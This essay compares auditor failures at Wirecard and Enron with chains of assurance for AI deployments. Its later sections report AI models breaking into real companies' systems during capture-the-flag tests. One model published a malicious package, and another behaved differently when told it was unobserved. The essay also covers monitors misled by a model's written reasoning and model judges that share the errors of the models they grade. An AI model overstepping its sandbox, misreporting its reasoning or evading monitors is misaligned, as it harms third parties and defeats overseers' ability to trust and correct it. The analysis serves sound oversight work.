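In Germany, one court can use a "model case" to settle questions that many investors' suits have in common. A Bavarian court decided in February 2025 that claims against EY did not belong in the Wirecard model case, and the Federal Court of Justice confirmed this in October 2026. The news report *Wirecard-Skandal* described the Bavarian decision as a blow to shareholders' hopes of compensation. But the shareholders' lawyers welcomed the October ruling, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026), because they want to resume suits that courts had suspended.

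Both reactions make sense. The ruling concerns which procedure shareholders can use, not whether EY is liable. Their lawsuits can now go ahead, but separately, and someone who lost €3,000 may decide that suing EY is not worth the cost. Because shareholders have no contract with a company's auditor, they also generally have to prove that it harmed them intentionally and in breach of good morals. German courts can infer this if the auditor certified accounts recklessly.

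Jaffé is suing EY for about €1.5 billion in Stuttgart, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wirecard insolvency administrator demands 1.5 billion euros from EY*. The suit reached the court in December 2023. The old limits on damages apply, which cap liability for negligence at €4 million per audit, or €40 million for ten audits. To recover more, Jaffé has to show that EY's auditors were more than negligent. That depends on what they knew, and much of the evidence is in EY's own papers. heise's *Wirecard scandal* reported that the Federal Court of Justice had ordered EY to give Jaffé information and access to its files.

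Jaffé has already won a smaller case against the people who ran Wirecard. Finextra's *Wirecard executives landed with 140 million damages bill in civil suit* reported that Braun and two other executives must pay €140 million plus interest. The case concerned an unsecured loan and a bond purchase involving a supposed business partner in Singapore, shortly before the collapse.

### Strict liability with a limit

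Some law professors would abolish the reliance defence. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Frank Partnoy proposed that whenever a client commits securities fraud, gatekeepers should pay an agreed share of the damages, with a minimum set by law, however carefully they checked. Coffee worried that this could bankrupt gatekeepers and suggested capping the payment at a multiple of what they had earned from the client.

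The two proposals can lead to very different payments. Suppose a company owes its investors $10 billion for fraud. Under Partnoy's plan, an auditor responsible for a 5 percent share would pay $500 million, whatever its fees were. Under Coffee's plan, if the multiple were ten times annual fees, an auditor that earned $52 million a year, as Andersen did from Enron, would pay $520 million, and one that earned $1 million a year would pay $10 million.

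Under either plan, gatekeepers would no longer benefit from not knowing. They could still rely on one another, but at their own risk, so they would have a reason to ask what the others had checked. An auditor that would owe $520 million if a fraud came to light should also drop a client paying $52 million a year once it believes the chance of that happening within the year is above 10 percent, even if the whole fee is profit.

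However, the payment has to be large enough. In the bond example, a bank has no reason to read the accounts closely if its liability is capped below 740, because reading them costs 7.4 and has a 1 percent chance of preventing a loss.

Strict liability also does not stop gatekeepers from leaving work to each other. In the model where two checkers caught less fraud than one, each checker lost 1,000 from any missed fraud, however careful it had been. A law could reduce this problem by making one named party liable for each important fact, such as whether the cash exists.

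Another objection is that gatekeepers would probably insure against the risk. If an insurer charged every audit firm the same premium, firms would have less incentive to check. Charging careless firms more would preserve that incentive, but the insurer would then have to judge the auditors' work. Insurers can rely on others too, as they did when they guaranteed Enron's prepays partly because of its balance sheet.

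Gatekeepers would also charge more, and might refuse young or complicated companies, including honest ones. Some of this would be useful, since companies that are harder to check should pay more. But a gatekeeper that discovered a fraud after signing would have a strong reason to keep quiet. A law could reduce what a gatekeeper owes if it reports the fraud itself.

Some scholars draw the opposite conclusion from the same doubts about underwriters. Donald Langevoort, whom Cote quotes in the WorldCom ruling, saw a strong practical case for holding underwriters liable for failing to inquire only when they were reckless, because they have too little time and too small a part in modern bond sales to do more. This would spare careful banks some unfair lawsuits, but it would also restore much of the advantage banks gain by not looking.

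The most serious objection is that a large judgment could destroy another audit firm. In March 2002 the US Justice Department charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies, which left four large audit firms instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

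Andersen collapsed after a criminal charge, so a limit on damages would not have saved it. But its fall makes any large penalty harder to use, because big companies now have few auditors to choose from. If a company has reached the ten-year limit on keeping one of the four largest audit firms, and a second firm can't audit it because it sells the company consulting, only two are left. If one of those failed, the company would have no choice of auditor.

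## Assurance of AI deployments by several parties

The developers of the most advanced AI models also use the same few outside checkers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. All three had used the same contractor, Irregular, whose test environment was online when it should have been sealed off.

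A business that uses AI may depend on half a dozen organisations. A developer trains the model, and an outside evaluator may test it. Another company builds a product around the model, and a business such as a bank uses it. An auditor or insurer may review the bank's controls, while regulators oversee the bank and, increasingly, the developer. Any of these organisations can offer assurance to the others or accept theirs without asking what it covers.

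### What each organisation examines

| Organisation | What it usually examines | What it starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's abilities and behaviour, mostly before release | Its own tests and reports from evaluators |
| Outside evaluator | Particular dangers, such as hacking, or the developer's argument that a risk is low | The developer's models, documents and staff |
| Company building the product | Whether the product works with the chosen model | The developer's documentation |
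| Deploying company | Whether the product suits its business | The builder's documentation and demonstrations |
| Auditor or insurer | Whether the deploying company has controls and follows them | The deploying company's records and answers |
| Regulator | Whether companies meet their legal duties | Reports from those companies |

Developers and evaluators do much of the testing, but often before the finished product exists. The deploying company has the finished product, connected to its own data and accounts, but it may know little about the model inside.

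Developers normally describe their tests in a system card, a public report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 included CyberGym and ExploitBench, two sets of tests that measure how well a model finds new software vulnerabilities. Developers often run such tests without the safeguards that customers get, to learn what the underlying model can do. This is a sensible way to estimate the danger, but a bank that buys the model with its safeguards gets a different system from the one tested.

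Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they mainly see what the developer shows them. In a 2025 pilot, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic supplied all of METR's non-public evidence, which consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. One document was a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, so METR could at least compare its doubts with that team's.

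An evaluator that depends on a developer for evidence can still disagree with the developer. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) examined the argument using non-public material and concluded in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

Other judgements rest on less direct evidence. Fortune (2025) described a panel of academics and governance experts that graded eight AI companies on safety, using public material and, for five of the companies, survey answers. The panel graded strictly, giving no company more than a C+. But like the agencies that rated Enron's debt, it could not take into account a problem that a company had left out of everything it published or submitted.

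### What the rules and proposals ask for

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can examine general-purpose AI models itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, seek access to their models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). FREP had no such powers over Wirecard. The Commission still needs people who know how to examine a model.

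Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these companies must have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

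Similarity is judged partly by comparing test scores, which can miss important differences. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. The other was not, and scored slightly worse on behaviour, but within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because its employees found it more usable. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

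The exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator is practical because the code should not stop every release when evaluators are busy. But it removes the outside check when evaluators are hardest to find.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the assessment results and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by disclosing that none were.

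*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit, in which outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using deep but secure access to non-public information. The audits would also cover how a developer uses AI internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. Auditors would use a scale of AI Assurance Levels, which could help a bank tell a brief review from a thorough one. But the bank could also rely on the level blindly, as investors did with investment-grade ratings.

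The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. Likewise, a financial audit does not replace bookkeeping. But the Forum recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which would usually leave the developer to decide when they are appropriate.

These rules and proposals mostly concern the developer. They can improve the first document in a chain of assurance, but a bank cannot use them to determine whether its own payment agent works.

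### The test environment that was online

The tests at Irregular were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its Claude models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

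In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

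Anthropic did not notice the three incidents at the time. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents within a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed either. The Next Web pointed out that the companies had disclosed every incident themselves and that no regulator had caught any.

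The review had also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Preparing evidence for an outsider led Anthropic to correct its count before METR had investigated anything.

### Who was supposed to check the isolation

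Irregular built the environment, and there is little doubt that it also set up the isolation. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". It had also chosen the fictional company's name, and its search for real companies with that name had missed a little-known website. OpenAI (2026) attributes its incident to a misconfiguration of Irregular's environment, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta said Irregular had incorrectly allowed internet access.

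It is much less clear who was meant to verify it. In its July report, Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said that neither company knew the machines were online, but it did not explain what each had understood. Irregular promised a clearer process for agreeing on how each test is set up, without saying who should have tested the connection.

In a letter of 10 August, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had verified its partner's environment (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Rep. Greg Casar called Anthropic's reply insufficient. In a second letter, on 2 September, he asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

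The case looks like a mandate gap, but the published accounts do not establish misplaced reliance. Anthropic could have checked the environment by trying to open a public website from inside it, which would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The evidence does not show why Anthropic failed to check. It may have believed that Irregular had done so, thought that a test full of fictional companies was low-risk, or not considered the question.

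Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports a simpler explanation. The company admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, and nothing in the post suggests that anybody had vouched for that configuration.

A common-cause failure is easier to establish, since one contractor's mistake affected three competing developers. Irregular has roughly 45 employees, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* It usually has 48 to 72 hours to run the thousands of simulations in a typical assessment. Break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer reading a small sample of transcripts would probably have missed them. Checking the connection beforehand would not have depended on finding such rare events.

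The companies' accounts also differ. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic's July report describes three scenarios, one for each incident. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents and that an outside reader could not test any of Irregular's statements.

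Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated. But the open connection also revealed behaviour that its pre-release audits had missed. Anthropic had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. Isolation would have protected the victims, but it would also have left Anthropic with a more favourable picture of its model.

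### Models that check models

In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The main evidence was Claude's own written reasoning. The members of Congress questioned that evidence in their August letter, citing Anthropic's earlier finding that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour.

Anthropic's September assessment used better evidence. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and that its own claims based on what Claude had said had been too strong. EY made a similar mistake when it accepted explanations from Wirecard's executives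 while auditing the company.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors, built on its model Claude Opus 4.8, would have made the same mistake. When the company tested it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

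However, evaluators should not always remove the reasoning. The monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. An evaluator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ.

A model that grades another model may also share its mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

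Some of this agreement has innocent causes. One wrong option may be more plausible than the others, and two models that disagree with a faulty answer key may both be right. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models improved.

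Suppose an AI agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and the evaluator uses a second model as a judge. The judge misses an error whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. If the judge is wrong on ten of those 100 tasks and matches the agent's answer on a third of the ten, it misses about three errors. If the judge tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent, it might be wrong on 50 of the 100 and match the agent's answer on 60 percent of those 50, so it would miss 30 errors.

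Choosing a judge from another developer may help, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it will help less among the best models. Giving the judge different evidence is usually safer. For example, to check whether an agent paid the right account, the evaluator can look at the bank's payment record and may not need a model's opinion.

### An agent that pays a bank's suppliers

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them with orders and sends instructions to the bank's payment system. Managers have assured the board that the agent cannot pay an account not on the bank's register of suppliers. The table traces this claim through six invented documents, starting with the one furthest from the model.

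| Document | Evidence behind it | System examined |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's file on the bank | The bank's annual statement that its auditor found the controls adequate | None |
| Auditor's report | The bank's risk assessment, two managers' signatures and 40 past payments, all to registered accounts | Records from the live system |
| Bank's risk assessment | The builder's test report | None |
| Builder's test report | 500 attempted payments to unregistered accounts, all blocked | The product, with a practice register that the agent could not change |
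| Outside evaluator's report | 400 simulated office tasks, in which the model rarely exceeded its permissions | The model before release |
| Developer's system card | The developer's own tests and the evaluator's results | The model before release |

After the builder's test, the bank let the agent update suppliers' account numbers, because employees were spending hours typing in the changes. A fraudster now sends an email in a supplier's name with a new account number. The agent enters the number in the register and pays €80,000 to that account the next day.

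All six documents and the claim are accurate. The agent registered the account before paying it, so it did not pay an unregistered account.

Nobody tested the version that the bank was using. The auditor came closest because its 40 payments came from the live system, but the fraudulent payment would have passed the same test. The builder's test was serious, but this fraud was impossible in the system it tested. Its 500 successes were good evidence about the practice register, but they gave the bank no evidence about the register it was actually using.

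The developer's system card advised customers to limit the model's permissions and test their own products. The builder assumed the bank would retest after changing a permission, and the bank assumed the builder's test still applied. This is a mandate gap, and a seventh organisation would not close it by reading the documents from the other six. If the developer then cited the bank's experience as evidence that its model was safe for payments, the reliance would also become circular.

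### Rebuilding the chain

The claim should have one named owner, the bank's head of payments, because only the bank controls what the agent can do in the live system. The builder is still responsible for its software and the developer for its model, but neither can guarantee what the bank's settings allow the agent to do.

The owner's first task is to replace the claim with one that would protect the money. For example, the bank could promise that no payment goes to a new or changed account until an employee has telephoned the supplier on a number the bank already had. The payment system should enforce this rather than the agent, because a model that follows an instruction 999 times in 1,000 will still occasionally make a payment without the call. The agent cannot do so if the payment system rejects every such account without a confirmed call and the agent has no permission to record one.

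An evaluator should then take evidence directly from the running system. She can export the agent's permissions herself instead of accepting the builder's description of them. She can also open an account at another bank, send a €1 invoice payable to that account, and see whether the money arrives. The other bank's statement would be external confirmation.

Her report should state the model and product versions, the permissions, the date, and which attacks she did and did not try. It should lapse when any component changes. Suppose the developer updates the model four times a year, the builder updates the product every month, and the bank changes a setting 20 times a year. That makes 36 changes a year, so an annual test describes a version that lasts about ten days on average.

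The bank should therefore automate most of the tests and repeat them after every change. If a round of 300 attempted frauds costs €30 in computing, 36 rounds a year cost €1,080. It should also plant false requests in the agent's ordinary work between changes, as it might with a human checker, and include forgeries that outsiders have designed.

Finally, contracts should require each party to report red flags to the next. If the evaluator finds that a polite email can get the model to ignore a rule, the builder and the bank need to know, even if the developer paid for the test. In the Irregular case, the companies passed on the warning quickly once somebody had noticed the problem. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Before the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed the models' unauthorised communication in late May,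 but nobody escalated it, according to Casar's second letter.

A duty to report could produce many trivial warnings, and developers have good reasons to keep some vulnerabilities secret until they fix them. The contract could limit the duty to findings that contradict a claim the next party relies on. Even then, the redesigned chain would not stop an employee who takes a bribe to log a telephone call that never happened.

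Anthropic has adopted some similar measures for its own tests. It asks outside partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under supervision, state what is out of bounds and monitor runs as they happen. These tasks are clear, but the published list does not include a separate check by Anthropic that the partner has done them.

### How far the comparison with accounting holds

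Accounting has settled rules about what an unqualified opinion covers. AI assurance has no equivalent, so two evaluators can both call a model safe after doing quite different work. According to Anthropic, designing tests that reliably find every failure before release is an unsolved problem. A common standard could make reports easier to compare, but if it came too early, evaluators might all use the same inadequate tests.

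Financial auditors also have stronger rights to information than AI evaluators, who often have to negotiate for access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. Readers therefore get METR's honest conclusion but may not see all the evidence for it.

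An AI model may also react to being tested. Managers can likewise behave better during an audit, but an auditor can also check last year's invoices, which cannot react. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the results meant for real systems.

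AI evaluators can often repeat the event they are studying, which is a large advantage. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 in the middle of an attack, change one piece of evidence and compare the results. Enron's investigators could not rerun the June 1999 board meeting to see whether the directors would have approved LJM1 after hearing what Andersen's partners thought of it. Anthropic also had a transcript of every step, whereas the Enron investigators had to work from minutes and directors' memories.

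As with planted errors, however, repeating a test reveals little about situations the test leaves out. Cheap tests are most useful when the evaluator spends the savings on testing new scenarios.

The comparison with fraud is also imperfect, because there is no evidence that Irregular or the developers meant to deceive anyone about the test environment. Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders is a closer parallel than Wirecard's forged letters. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that outside observers would not see its answers. This is weak evidence of concealment, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions themselves, but it is still a good reason to check what a model did before accepting its explanation.

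### Who should pay the evaluator

Letting developers pay for testing makes good practical sense. They need tests before release, when nobody else has the model, and they can afford specialists and computing that a charity or small agency may not have. They also want to know about dangerous abilities before their customers do. An evaluator that works with several developers can compare their models and use what it learns from one when testing another.

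Part of the case against this is Coffee's argument about auditors with too much to lose from a single client. The argument is stronger for AI evaluators because there are only a handful of leading AI developers. An evaluator with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left, and a client can also withhold its next model from the evaluator.

Irregular's report shows some signs of this dependence. In it, Irregular calls the developers "customers" and says it waited to publish until they had commented, out of respect for their processes. Waiting may have been reasonable while victims were still being notified, but Irregular also gave no total number of incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a fuller account of its own failed test that summer. According to The Record, the institute gave the number of incidents, the models involved and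 the times of detection, and committed to an independent review.

Public funding did not prevent that failure. The institute had given models internet access so that they could work like real attackers, but it had not explicitly told them how they were allowed to use it. OpenAI wrote that the institute identified 19 unsanctioned events, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. Its monitoring was much better than Irregular's, but one comparison is not enough to establish that public funding was the reason.

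Changing who pays would also leave the problem of access unsolved. METR is a non-profit, but its investigation of the 2026 incidents depended on an agreement with Anthropic. The terms were generous and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who could share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and any extension needed both sides' consent.

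Developers could instead pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the evaluator and guarantee its access and its right to publish. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator. They could still hire firms like Irregular for private advice, but would not present that advice as independent assurance. A levy would not be enough by itself, since FREP was funded by one and still waited for KPMG's findings on Wirecard.
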